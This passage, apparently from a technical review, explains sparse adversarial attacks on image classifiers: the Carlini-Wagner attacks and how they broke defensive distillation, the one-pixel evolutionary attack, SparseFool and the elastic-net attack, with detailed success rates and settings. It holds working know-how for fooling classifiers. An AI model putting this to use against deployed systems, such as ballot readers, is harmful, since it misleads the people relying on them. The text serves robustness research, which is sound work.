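The L2 attack minimises a weighted sum:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \, f(x+\delta)$$

Here the constant $c$ sets the weight of the loss $f$. To satisfy the box constraint, Carlini and Wagner write each altered value as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w_i$, and optimise over $w$. For a target class $t$, the loss is

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'), \; -\kappa\Big)$$

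With $\kappa = 0$, their usual setting, the loss is the amount by which the target's logit falls short of the largest other logit, and it stays at zero once the target's logit is at least as large. With a larger $\kappa$, the loss keeps decreasing until the target leads by $\kappa$. The untargeted version is the margin, cut off at zero.

Carlini and Wagner chose this loss from seven candidates. Another candidate used the same formula with probabilities in place of logits. On MNIST with random targets, the logit version succeeded every time and the probability version in 44% of cases. With the hardest target for each picture, the success rates were 100% and 18%.

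The derivative of a softmax probability explains the gap:

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i} = p_t \left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The factor $p_t$ multiplies everything in the brackets. If the target's logit is 20 below that of the leading class, $p_t$ is at most about two billionths, so the slope is tiny however strongly the pixel affects the logits. The slope of the confidence in the correct class is also tiny when that confidence is close to 1, because it shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the other classes. An attack that directly minimises a confidence close to 1 therefore has almost no slope to follow at the start. The slope of the difference of logits has no such factor.

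Small slopes also make it impossible to find a good value for $c$. To move away from the original picture, the attack needs a $c$ larger than the inverse of the slope. With a loss that requires only a target probability of at least 0.5, the average $c$ was a million. The slope then grows exponentially as the picture approaches the target class. For a softmax-based loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about one millionth at the original picture and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A $c$ large enough for the first step therefore makes the loss outweigh the L2 term later on, and the attack no longer keeps the perturbation small. The target's logit, by contrast, changes almost linearly between the original and adversarial pictures, so one value of $c$ can work for the whole search.

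The best $c$ is usually the smallest one for which the attack succeeds. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. It always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but the perturbations were larger. In 70% of cases, the smallest working value gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one found, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. The L0 attack looks for this value by starting $c$ very low, such as at $10^{-4}$, and doubling it until the L2 attack succeeds or $c$ passes a limit such as $10^{10}$.

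### How many pixels it needs

Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with the logit and probability versions of JSMA on the first 1,000 test pictures of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with no cap on the number of changes. The table gives the average number of changes for a random target and for each picture's easiest and hardest targets.

| Attack | MNIST easiest | MNIST random | MNIST hardest | CIFAR-10 easiest | CIFAR-10 random | CIFAR-10 hardest |
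|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA, logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA, probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |

Every attack succeeded on every picture, except that JSMA with logits reached the hardest MNIST target in only 98% of cases.

Carlini and Wagner normally count pixels, but they relax this rule for comparisons with attacks that count single colour values, as JSMA does. They do not state which count the CIFAR-10 figures use. The ranking holds either way, because even if JSMA's 58 changes are single values, they cover at least 19 pixels, more than the 13 reported for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

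The attack also works on ImageNet, where Carlini and Wagner tested it on Inception v3, a network that takes pictures of 299 × 299 = 89,401 pixels. On average, the attack changed 48 pixels (0.05% of the picture) when any wrong class would do, 410 (0.5%) for a random target and 5,200 (5.8%) for the class that the network considered least likely. For random targets, the share is smaller than on MNIST, where the attack changed 16 pixels, or 2%.

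The attack was two to ten times slower than Carlini and Wagner's optimised version of JSMA on the smaller pictures. It took much longer on ImageNet than on the smaller pictures, but no run took more than a few minutes.

Later searches found much smaller sets. Croce and Hein ran several untargeted attacks on the same two networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a median of 44 pixels on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, while CornerSearch, which combines extreme changes to single pixels, needed 7 and 2. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack barely improved on JSMA's median of 46 and succeeded on only 87.9% of the pictures. It may have done so much worse than in the original tests because both the networks and the code were different. But CornerSearch's results show that the sets left after removal can be several times larger than necessary.

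### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner developed the attack to test a defence called defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, had proposed. The defence uses a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}$$

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender trains a first network on ordinary labels at a high temperature and uses its probabilities as new labels. The label for a badly written 7 might become 60% 7 and 40% 1. A second network with the same design learns from these softer labels at the same temperature, then classifies new pictures at a temperature of 1. Papernot and colleagues expected this to produce a smoother classifier with smaller gradients for an attacker to exploit.

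At a temperature of 100, JSMA's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The often-repeated drop from 95% to 0.5% is the MNIST result. Each figure comes from 900 attempts with at most 112 changes. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly.

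After distillation, the gradients' average size was below $10^{-40}$ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 8 pictures before. The gradients shrank simply because the logits grew. During training the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger, and at a temperature of 1 they are no longer divided. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits' absolute values summed to 482 on average in a distilled network and 5.8 in an ordinary one. With logits as large as the distilled network's, the softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1, and in 32-bit arithmetic most gradients round to zero. Papernot and colleagues had instead taken the tiny gradients to mean that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

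An attacker can undo this by dividing the logits by 100 again. The division doesn't change which logit is largest, so every adversarial example for the rescaled network also fools the defended one. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) added this division to JSMA, used a simpler score, and searched over single pixels instead of pairs. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of pictures against distilled MNIST networks, changing 36.4 pixels on average, and on 86% against an ordinary network, changing 45. They note that the comparison is not quite fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

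The removal attack did not need this correction, because its loss already uses logits. It succeeded on every picture for both distilled networks. For random targets it changed 19 pixels on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10, compared with 16 and 13 on the ordinary networks, so the defence forced it to change only two or three more pixels. Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, but the distance that their L2 attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (correlation −0.05).

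They confirmed the result without using the defended network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network with a large $\kappa$, so that it misclassified the altered pictures with high confidence, and then showed those pictures to the distilled network. At $\kappa = 40$, the distilled network misclassified all of them too.

Carlini and Wagner explain less completely why the older attacks failed. They argue that JSMA with logits fails because distillation magnifies its flaw of giving unlikely classes too much weight. But multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every saliency score by 10,000, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. This is consistent with Wiyatno and Xu's later success with logits on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner also could not explain why dividing the logits did not make the fast gradient sign method work.

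### What a failed attack can show

A failed attack alone is not evidence of robustness, because the search can miss small sets of pixels that would change the classifier's answer. JSMA's 0.45% success rate on distilled MNIST networks reflected the limits of JSMA, since changing sets of about 19 pixels could fool those networks.

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, acknowledged that attackers could now evade the defence. They attributed this to gradient masking, which destroys the gradients that attacks rely on without removing the network's errors. They proposed a variant that adds a class for suspicious inputs. They checked for masking by transferring attacks from other networks, but called their MNIST tests preliminary.

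The same mistake was common in other defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven relied on gradients being unusable.

Masking can also arise without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to tell filled bubbles on ballots from empty ones. Standard gradient attacks failed on some pictures even with no limit on the size of the change. An unlimited attack could turn one kind of bubble into the other, so these failures cannot be explained by robustness. Rounding had again set the gradients to zero. The researchers solved the problem with a loss based on the difference of logits, which they describe as an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's.

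Gradients can also mislead a sparse attack when they don't vanish. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested two CIFAR-10 models trained to resist Sparse-PGD, a gradient-based attack. Sparse-PGD failed on 75% to 84% of the pictures, while a random search that used no gradients failed on 35% to 61%.

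## Changing a single pixel by evolutionary search

The one-pixel attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai needs only a network's output probabilities, not its gradients, so it works with black-box access and cannot be misled by gradients. It takes the fixed-budget form with $k = 1$ and searches for the pixel position and colour that most raise the probability of a target class, or most lower that of the correct class.

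A successful one-pixel attack on a correctly classified picture changes the fewest pixels possible, because the classifier's answer cannot change unless at least one pixel does. A failed attack does not rule out a one-pixel change that would work.

### Five numbers and 400 candidates

Su and colleagues encode a change to one pixel as five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. A candidate for $k$ pixels has $5k$ numbers, so it can change at most $k$ pixels without a separate constraint to enforce the limit.

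The search uses differential evolution, a general-purpose optimisation method from the 1990s that improves a whole population of candidates at once:

1. Draw 400 random candidates, the first parents.
2. For each parent, create one child by combining three randomly chosen candidates.
3. Apply each child's change to the picture and read off the network's probabilities.
4. Compare each child with its own parent and keep the better of the two.
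5. Go back to step 2, for at most 100 generations.

In step 1, the search spreads positions evenly over the picture and draws colour values, on a scale from 0 to 255, from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. Nearly a third of these values fall outside the scale and must be clipped to satisfy the box constraint. After clipping, about two thirds of the starting candidates have at least one colour channel at 0 or 255.

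The child in step 2 comes from the formula

$$v = z_{r_1} + F\,(z_{r_2} - z_{r_3}), \qquad F = 0.5$$

where $z_{r_1}$, $z_{r_2}$ and $z_{r_3}$ are three different candidates. Suppose they are (10, 20, 200, 30, 30), (14, 18, 250, 90, 10) and (8, 22, 150, 50, 50). Half the difference between the last two is (3, −2, 50, 20, −20), so the child is (13, 18, 250, 50, 10), a somewhat redder pixel a few places away from the first.

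Earlier revisions of the paper print a plus sign between $z_{r_2}$ and $z_{r_3}$, which must be a misprint. With a plus sign, the children's average would be twice the population's average, and a population that had settled on column 20 of a 32-column picture would keep producing children at column 40. With a minus sign, the steps are large while the candidates are spread out and shrink as the candidates converge. The latest revision by Su and colleagues has the minus sign, and so does the description of the standard method in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Standard differential evolution also has a crossover step, which mixes the child's numbers with its parent's, but Su and colleagues leave it out.

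Each child competes only with its own parent, so one very good candidate cannot immediately displace all the others. This keeps the population varied for longer and lowers the risk that the search settles on a mediocre pixel.

These comparisons also avoid the tiny softmax slopes that Carlini and Wagner had to work around. A child with a target probability of two billionths replaces a parent with one billionth, just as a child with 60% would replace a parent with 30%. The search gets stuck only if rounding makes the probabilities exactly equal.

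The stopping rule depends on the experiment. In the first CIFAR-10 tests, the search stops once the target class reaches a probability of 90% (an earlier revision of the paper gives 50%). In later tests, it stops as soon as the target class becomes more probable than the original one. On ImageNet, it stops when the probability of the correct class falls below 5%.

A full run takes 40,000 evaluations of the network, and the averages on the three CIFAR-10 networks were between 12,400 and 20,000. Trying all eight extreme colours at every pixel would take only 8,192.

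### How far one pixel moves a picture

As in the three-pixel example in the first section, changing one greyscale pixel moves a picture along one axis of the space of all pictures, and changing $k$ pixels moves it within a $k$-dimensional slice. A colour pixel has three axes, so on CIFAR-10 the one-pixel search covers 1,024 three-dimensional slices of a 3,072-dimensional space. An ordinary L2 or L∞ attack can move the picture a small distance in any direction, whereas the one-pixel attack can move it in very few directions but as far as the box constraint allows.

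Changing one pixel can move an image quite far. On a 0-to-1 scale, turning a colour pixel from black to white moves the image a straight-line distance of $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.031, a common limit for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, moves it $0.031 \times \sqrt{3072}$, about 1.72. The successful attacks on CIFAR-10 changed each colour channel by 123 to 145 out of 255 on average, so they typically covered about half the maximum distance.

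One-pixel attacks don't contradict Ian Goodfellow and co-authors' explanation of adversarial examples, which is that many tiny changes, each in a different dimension, add up to a large effect on the output. Su and colleagues suggest that this explanation may be unnecessary, since changing one dimension is enough. But the explanation concerns changes that are small in every pixel, whereas a one-pixel attack makes a large change to one pixel.

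### Two versions of CIFAR-10

The attack's best-known success rates come from an altered set of pictures, the 300,000-picture CIFAR-10 test set on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Su and colleagues found that this set contained duplicated, rotated, clipped and blurred pictures, and some with a few random bad pixels. They later repeated the experiment on the original test set. Both experiments used three convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture: the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. Each untargeted rate below comes from 500 pictures.

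| Pictures and search | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle version, evolutionary search | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle version, random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Original test set, evolutionary search | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

(The latest revision lowers the 72.85% to 71.66%.)

The Kaggle test counted an untargeted attack as successful if any of nine targeted attacks worked. This way of counting does not explain the higher rates, because Su and colleagues computed the rate both ways on the original pictures and got similar results. On AllConv, for example, the rate was 22.67% from targeted attacks and 22.60% from direct untargeted ones.

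The alterations to the Kaggle pictures lower the network's confidence before the attack begins, which makes them a likelier cause of the gaps of 32 to 46 percentage points between the two tests than the inclusion of misclassified pictures. The original-set test used only correctly classified pictures, whereas the Kaggle test also included misclassified ones, apparently with the network's own answer as the starting class. Misclassified pictures are probably closer to a boundary between classes and easier to flip. But the networks classified 85% to 88% of pictures correctly, and if they did about as well on Kaggle's, misclassified pictures made up at most 15% of the sample, too few to account for the gaps.

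The original-set rates are therefore the better guide to ordinary pictures, and most later studies also count only correctly classified pictures. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), for example, did this while keeping the search settings. Changing one pixel changed the network's answer for between 23% and 35% of the CIFAR-10 pictures tested, depending on the network.

Reaching a chosen class is much harder. On the original pictures, targeted attacks succeeded in only 3.4% to 5.6% of attempts. The Kaggle pictures were again easier to attack. The average picture could be moved to about two other classes, and one picture of a dog could be moved to all nine. The classes an attack can reach also depend on the starting class. For example, it was far easier to turn cats into dogs than into cars. Changing three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate on AllConv from 68.71%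 to 86.53%.

### What the random baseline implies

Random search did surprisingly well on AllConv and NiN, and Su and colleagues conclude that vulnerable pixels are common in those networks. On VGG16, evolutionary search succeeded about four times as often as random search, so vulnerable pixels must be rarer there.

Any estimate of how common successful single-pixel changes are depends on how many tries the random search had. The paper describes 100 random changes per picture, but also gives 80,000 evaluations for both methods. If 100 random tries have an even chance of success on a picture, about 0.7% of all single-pixel changes to it must work. If an even chance takes 80,000 tries, the share could be less than one in 100,000.

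The smaller number of tries seems more plausible. With 80,000 tries, a random search would test about 78 colours at each pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture, so it would be unlikely to miss three quarters of the VGG16 pictures that evolutionary search can flip. But if the random search had only 100 tries, the comparison was uneven, because the evolutionary search had up to 40,000 evaluations for each of nine target classes. In that case, the baseline shows that single-pixel weaknesses were easy to find at random in two of the networks, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is due to evolution rather than the larger number of tries.

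### One pixel in a larger picture

For ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified 57% of the pictures correctly. They reduced the pictures to 227 × 227 pixels before the attack, so the changed pixel is one of the network's input pixels. Resizing might erase a change to a single pixel in the original photograph.

The search minimised the confidence in the correct class and succeeded on 16.04% of the pictures. The sample is 150 pictures in one revision and 105 in the latest, but neither size gives exactly 16.04% (24 of 150 is 16.00%, and 17 of 105 is 16.19%). With samples this small, the true rate could be from about 10% to 23%. The search used the same number of evaluations as for CIFAR-10, although each picture has 50 times as many positions, so a longer search might have succeeded on more pictures.

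After the attack, AlexNet gave the winning wrong class an average probability of only 22.91%. Su and colleagues interpret this as a nearly uniform distribution over the classes, which is an overstatement because a uniform distribution would give each of the 1,000 classes 0.1%. They attribute the low confidence to the objective, which lowers the probability of the correct class without targeting any particular wrong class.

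The three-class example in the first section showed that this objective can make the search miss a pixel that would change the answer, though this may have made little difference here. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, reran differential evolution on AlexNet with 1,000 pictures, up to 40,000 evaluations and an objective based on the margin, and it succeeded on 15.4% of the pictures.

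### The older figure of 70.97%

Surveys often report that changing one pixel fools a network on 70.97% of pictures, with 97.47% confidence. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) is an early example. Both numbers come from a version of the paper that Su and colleagues posted in November 2017, two months before the survey. They are averages over the three CIFAR-10 networks, whose success rates were then 73.80%, 73.04% and 66.08%.

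That version describes the images only as the CIFAR-10 test set, but its success rates are so close to the later Kaggle results that they suggest the images came from Kaggle's test set. Later revisions lowered the average success rate to 68.36% and then 67.97%. Average confidence fell much further, to about 74%, perhaps because the first searches continued until confidence in the target class reached 99%. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, the average success rate is about 30% and the confidence is between 54% and 60%.

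The latest revision still contains the early claim that a single pixel can fool the networks on most natural pictures, although the success rates it reports are now 35.20% and 31.40%.

### Later variants of the search

When the population converges on one pixel, the search does not show how many others would have worked. Zhao and colleagues ran the one-pixel attack ten times on each CIFAR-10 picture, and the ten runs together found an average of only 1.3 to 2.7 different pixels per vulnerable picture.

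Their own variant lowers the score of candidates that crowd together. If $q_i$ is a candidate's original score and $d_{ij}$ is the distance in pixels between candidates $i$ and $j$, the new score on CIFAR-10 is

$$q_i' = \frac{q_i}{\sum_j s(d_{ij})}, \qquad s(d) = \max(0,\; 1 - d/4)$$

The sum includes the candidate itself, which contributes 1. If the only other candidate within four pixels is one pixel away, it adds 0.75, so the score is divided by 1.75. The variant then pools parents and children and discards the lower-scoring half, but always keeps the candidate with the best original score.

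A single run found 37 to 42 pixels in each vulnerable picture, about 4% of its pixels, that could each change the classifier's answer alone. Yet the share of pictures found vulnerable barely rose, for instance from 27.2% to 28.4% on one network. A separate small search at every pixel gave almost the same share. On CIFAR-10, ordinary differential evolution therefore already finds most of the pictures whose classification one pixel can change, and a more advanced search can improve little except speed and the variety of pixels found.

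ImageNet images have many more pixel positions, so the choice of search could matter more there. Roith and colleagues tested consensus-based optimisation, in which all candidates drift towards an average of the population that gives better candidates more weight, while random noise keeps them exploring. Its success rates were within half a percentage point of differential evolution's on all three networks, but its successful runs needed fewer evaluations. On AlexNet the median was 310, compared with 785 for differential evolution.

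Natural evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient from small random steps, succeeded on only 1.7% to 3.1% of pictures. The steps may have been too small. At the setting Roith and colleagues normally used, a typical step moves the position by about a fifth of a pixel, so most trials land on the same pixel and give little information about where to move next. Differential evolution can jump across the picture as long as its candidates are far apart.

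*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists many other variants among 32 studies, and their main advantage is again speed. RISOPA combines evolution with gradient information and runs 57 times faster than differential evolution with similar success, but it needs partial access to the model. OPPSLA automatically writes a small program that decides which pixels to try, and it needs about a third as many evaluations. Morshed and colleagues warn against ranking the variants by success rate because the studies used different networks, pictures and rules.

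### Weak networks and newer ones

The CIFAR-10 networks in the original experiments misclassified more than one in ten unaltered pictures, so the attack might work only on weak models. Two sets of reruns from 2025 partly resolve this question.

| Pictures | Network | Rerun by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | Zhao and colleagues | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | Zhao and colleagues | 32.0% |
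| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Zhao and colleagues | 27.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | Roith and colleagues | 15.4% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | Zhao and colleagues | 10.4% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | Roith and colleagues | 11.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Zhao and colleagues | 10.6% |
| ImageNet | Inception v3 | Roith and colleagues | 7.1% |

Zhao and colleagues used only correctly classified pictures and combined the results of ten runs per picture on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. Roith and colleagues limited the search to 10,000 evaluations for VGG-16 and Inception v3, a quarter of the number for AlexNet, which may have lowered the rates for those two networks.

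On CIFAR-10, the more accurate networks were harder to fool. VGG16 classified 86% of unaltered pictures correctly, NiN 91% and ResNet-18 94%. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference, because ResNet-50 is far more accurate on ImageNet than AlexNet (76% against 57%), yet changing one pixel could flip the answer on about the same share of the pictures that each had classified correctly. The architecture doesn't reliably predict the success rate either, since VGG16's rate was 31.4% in the experiment by Su and colleagues and 58.4% in the rerun. The extra runs may account for some of that difference, but the attack on NiN also had extra runs and its success rate fell slightly.

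Adversarial training made a larger difference. Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-18 on pictures in which an attack could change every value by up to 0.031, one with PGD and the other with TRADES, which balances accuracy against robustness. The one-pixel success rate fell from 27.2% to 13.9% with PGD and 9.2% with TRADES. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* had argued that a network can be vulnerable to ordinary attacks but not to one-pixel attacks, or the reverse. These results suggest that the two weaknesses at least overlap, because training against many small changes also protected against a single large one.

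The networks in the 2025 reruns were all designed between 2012 and 2015. Many current image models are vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. Morshed and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2026 and found almost no standardised one-pixel results for vision transformers, or for the image-processing parts of models that handle both pictures and text. They caution that this gap is not evidence that newer models are more or less robust.

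Anyone testing the one-pixel attack will need to check the search settings. The version in torchattacks, a software library of ready-made attacks, defaults to a population of 10 and 10 steps, or roughly 100 evaluations per picture. Su and colleagues allowed 40,000, so a low success rate at the default settings could simply reflect the shorter search.

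## Replacing the pixel count with total change in SparseFool

The one-pixel attack can need 40,000 evaluations on a small picture, and every extra pixel gives it more numbers to search over. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) is a faster white-box attack that minimises the total change (the L1 norm) instead of the number of changed pixels, and treats the boundary between two classes as flat. Simple sorting solves the resulting problem, so the attack takes only seconds on an ImageNet picture.

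### Why L1 favours few changes

In the four-pixel example, the L1 solution started with the pixel that had the largest weight $|w_i|$, while the L2 solution spread the change across every pixel. L2 squares each pixel's change, so the first small change to any pixel adds almost nothing to the total. L1 increases at the same rate however much a pixel has already changed, so the solution leaves pixels with smaller weights alone until those with larger weights reach their limits.

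The norms between L1 and L2 show the transition. The Lp norm raises each change to the power $p$, adds up the results and takes the $p$-th root. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give a formula for the smallest change that reaches a plane, in which

$$|\delta_i| \propto |w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

A pixel with half the leading pixel's weight moves half as far at $p = 2$, a tenth as far at $p = 1.3$, and hardly at all at $p = 1.01$, where the exponent is 100.

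L1 is also convex. If no value can change by more than 1, it is the largest convex function that never exceeds the count of changed values. The smallest total change that alters the answer is therefore a lower bound on the smallest count. If that total is 3.2, for example, at least four values have to change. However, an L1 attack on a neural network may miss the smallest total, so the total it finds is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

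*Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted ℓ1 Minimization* (Candès, Wakin and Boyd, 2007) traces the idea of replacing a count with the L1 norm to a 1973 proposal for analysing seismic recordings. It also describes conditions under which minimising L1 provably finds the sparsest solution of a system of linear equations, for instance when the equations are random and the solution is sparse enough. A neural network with a box constraint does not generally meet these conditions.

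### When L1 misses the sparsest answer

With the box constraint, the strongest pixel may not have enough room to move. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) derived the best step for a linear score and a fixed L1 budget. The step takes the values in order of weight and moves each as far as the valid range allows until the budget is used up. Finding the smallest set of pixels instead requires ranking them by weight times available room. The two orders agree if every pixel has the same room, but they can differ if a pixel with a large weight is already close to black or white.

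The gap can be large. Suppose the score is 1.4, ten pixels have weight 3 but can each move by only 0.05, and one pixel has weight 2 and can move by 0.75. Moving that one pixel by 0.7 is enough, but minimising the L1 norm changes the other ten instead, because their total change is only 0.47.

L1 can also miss the sparsest answer without a box. Candès and colleagues give an example with three unknowns and two equations:

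$$2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 1, \qquad x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 = 1$$

Setting $x_2 = 1$ and the others to zero satisfies both conditions, with a total of 1. The L1 solution is $x_1 = x_3 = 1/3$, which has a smaller total of 2/3 but two nonzero entries. Targeted attacks can have the same problem, because the target class must score higher than several other classes, and each of them adds a condition.

Candès and colleagues attribute such failures to the way L1 penalises large entries more than small ones, whereas the count treats all nonzero entries alike. They solve the problem repeatedly, weighting each entry by about one divided by its size in the previous solution. This often helps, but it can't fix the three-variable example, because the first L1 solution sets $x_2$ to zero and the next round then penalises $x_2$ even more heavily.

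### From a boundary point to a plane

SparseFool first finds a point on the boundary using DeepFool, an L2 attack. DeepFool approximates the classifier by a linear one around the current picture, which turns the boundary with each rival class into a plane. It then moves the picture straight to the nearest plane and repeats both steps until the label changes. In their experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthened the final perturbation by 2% to make sure it crossed the boundary.

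SparseFool then repeats the following steps:

1. Run DeepFool from the current picture $x$ to get a boundary point $x_B$.
2. Compute the difference between the new class's and the original class's logit gradients at $x_B$. This vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary there, so it defines a plane through $x_B$.
3. Choose the value with the largest $|w_i|$ among those not yet used in this round, and move it as far as it would have to go to reach the plane alone.
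4. Clip the value to the valid range and mark it as used. If the picture has not reached the plane, go back to step 3.
5. If the classifier's answer has not changed, go back to step 1 with the altered picture.

Steps 3 and 4 form the linear solver, which solves the L1 problem exactly for a flat boundary, provided that the plane can be reached. Modas and colleagues rely on earlier findings that the boundaries of deep networks curve little near natural pictures. They expected one round to be enough, but the boundary is flat only locally, and a large change to a few values can move the picture to where the plane no longer matches the boundary. Step 5 corrects for this mismatch.

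Modas (2022) explains in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that DeepFool linearises the classifier at the current picture, while SparseFool linearises the decision boundary. SparseFool's solver also treats each colour channel separately, so changing a second channel of an already changed pixel counts in full, although the published results count pixels.

#### Two pixels instead of one

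The boundary in the four-pixel example is exactly flat, so DeepFool finds the correct plane in one step. The solver starts with pixel 1, which has the largest weight. It would need to darken this pixel by 0.5, but clipping stops the pixel at black after 0.4, so the solver brightens pixel 2 to make up the rest. The result is the L1 solution from the first section, which changes two pixels, although changing pixel 2 alone would have been enough.

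Modas and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions are often suboptimal, but suggest that they may be optimal for pictures very close to the boundary, where the linear approximation is more accurate. The solver misses the minimum even in the four-pixel example, which has no approximation error. Ranking the values by weight times room to move would fix this for a flat boundary, but it also favours larger moves, which are more likely to leave the region where the plane is accurate.

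#### How far to overshoot

The attack has one parameter, $\lambda \ge 1$, which is unrelated to the price per pixel in the weighted-sum form. Instead of a plane through $x_B$, the solver can aim at a parallel plane through

$$x + \lambda (x_B - x)$$

which lies beyond the boundary when $\lambda$ is above 1. In tests on 4,000 ImageNet pictures, values near 1 gave the sparsest changes but needed more rounds and failed more often. Larger values often finished in a single round and changed more pixels. In the four-pixel example, $\lambda = 2$ demands a fall in the score of 3.0 instead of 1.5. Pixels 1 and 2 can provide only 2.8, so the solver changes a third pixel that it does not need.

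### What clipping does to an L1 attack

DeepFool also has an L1 version, which puts each step entirely into the value with the largest weight and ignores the valid range of pixel values. On VGG-16 with ImageNet pictures, it fooled the network almost 100% of the time by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, or about 19 of 50,176. When Modas and colleagues clipped the finished pictures to the valid range, the success rate dropped to 13%.

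Clipping matters much less for L2 and L∞ attacks, because they spread small changes over almost every pixel and few values leave the valid range. The L1 version concentrates its change in a few values, and it appeared sparse mostly because it pushed those values outside the valid range.

Clipping after every step of L1-DeepFool did not help either, probably because the attack keeps choosing the same value after it has reached its limit. SparseFool avoids this by marking values as used, but it needs more pixels. On VGG-16, it fooled the network every time by changing a median of 0.18% of the pixels, or about 90.

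### Speed and sparsity

Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with JSMA and the one-pixel attack. For the one-pixel attack, they started with a limit of one pixel and raised it until the attack succeeded. The table gives their median percentages as numbers of pixels.

| Network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 13 pixels, 0.14 s | 38 pixels, 0.66 s | 74 pixels, 310 s |
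| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 11 pixels, 0.34 s | 23 pixels, 6.3 s | 1.5 pixels, 103 s |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels, 0.69 s | 40 pixels, 8.7 s | 2 pixels, 167 s |

All success rates were above 95%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to JSMA because it had to target a randomly chosen class, even though any wrong answer counted as a success. The one-pixel attack ran on only 100 pictures per network because it was slow.

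On CIFAR-10, SparseFool was about 270 times faster than the one-pixel attack but changed about seven times as many pixels. Part of the difference in pixel count may come from using $\lambda = 3$, which favours speed over sparsity. On MNIST, SparseFool changed fewer pixels than the one-pixel attack. Changing a digit's classification takes many more pixels, and the one-pixel attack's evolutionary search has to find good values for all of them at once.

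On four ImageNet networks, SparseFool always succeeded, changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels and taking 5 to 10 seconds on average. Setting the same number of randomly chosen values to black or white succeeded on only 10% to 18% of the pictures, so it matters which values are changed. Modas and colleagues did not run Carlini and Wagner's removal attack, which is slower but probably sparser. Its untargeted average on Inception v3 was 0.05%, while SparseFool's median on a network of that design was 0.14%.

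Adversarial training with small changes to every value raised the median number of pixels SparseFool changed on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 13 to 25. Modas and colleagues call the gain in robustness slight, although the count almost doubled. The attack's time also fell from 0.69 seconds to 0.30. They attribute this to the flatter boundaries of adversarially trained networks, which a plane approximates better.

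SparseFool can also keep each value within a chosen distance of the original. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the number of changed pixels stayed almost constant for any limit above about 25 on the 0-to-255 scale. This is surprising because the solver pushes every value except the last to its limit, so a tighter limit should require changing more values. Large moves may not have reduced the number of changed pixels much because they left the flat region and required extra rounds.

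### The elastic-net attack

SparseFool has the minimum-norm form. The elastic-net attack, which Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, had introduced a year earlier, puts L1 into a weighted sum:

$$\min_\delta \; c\,f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

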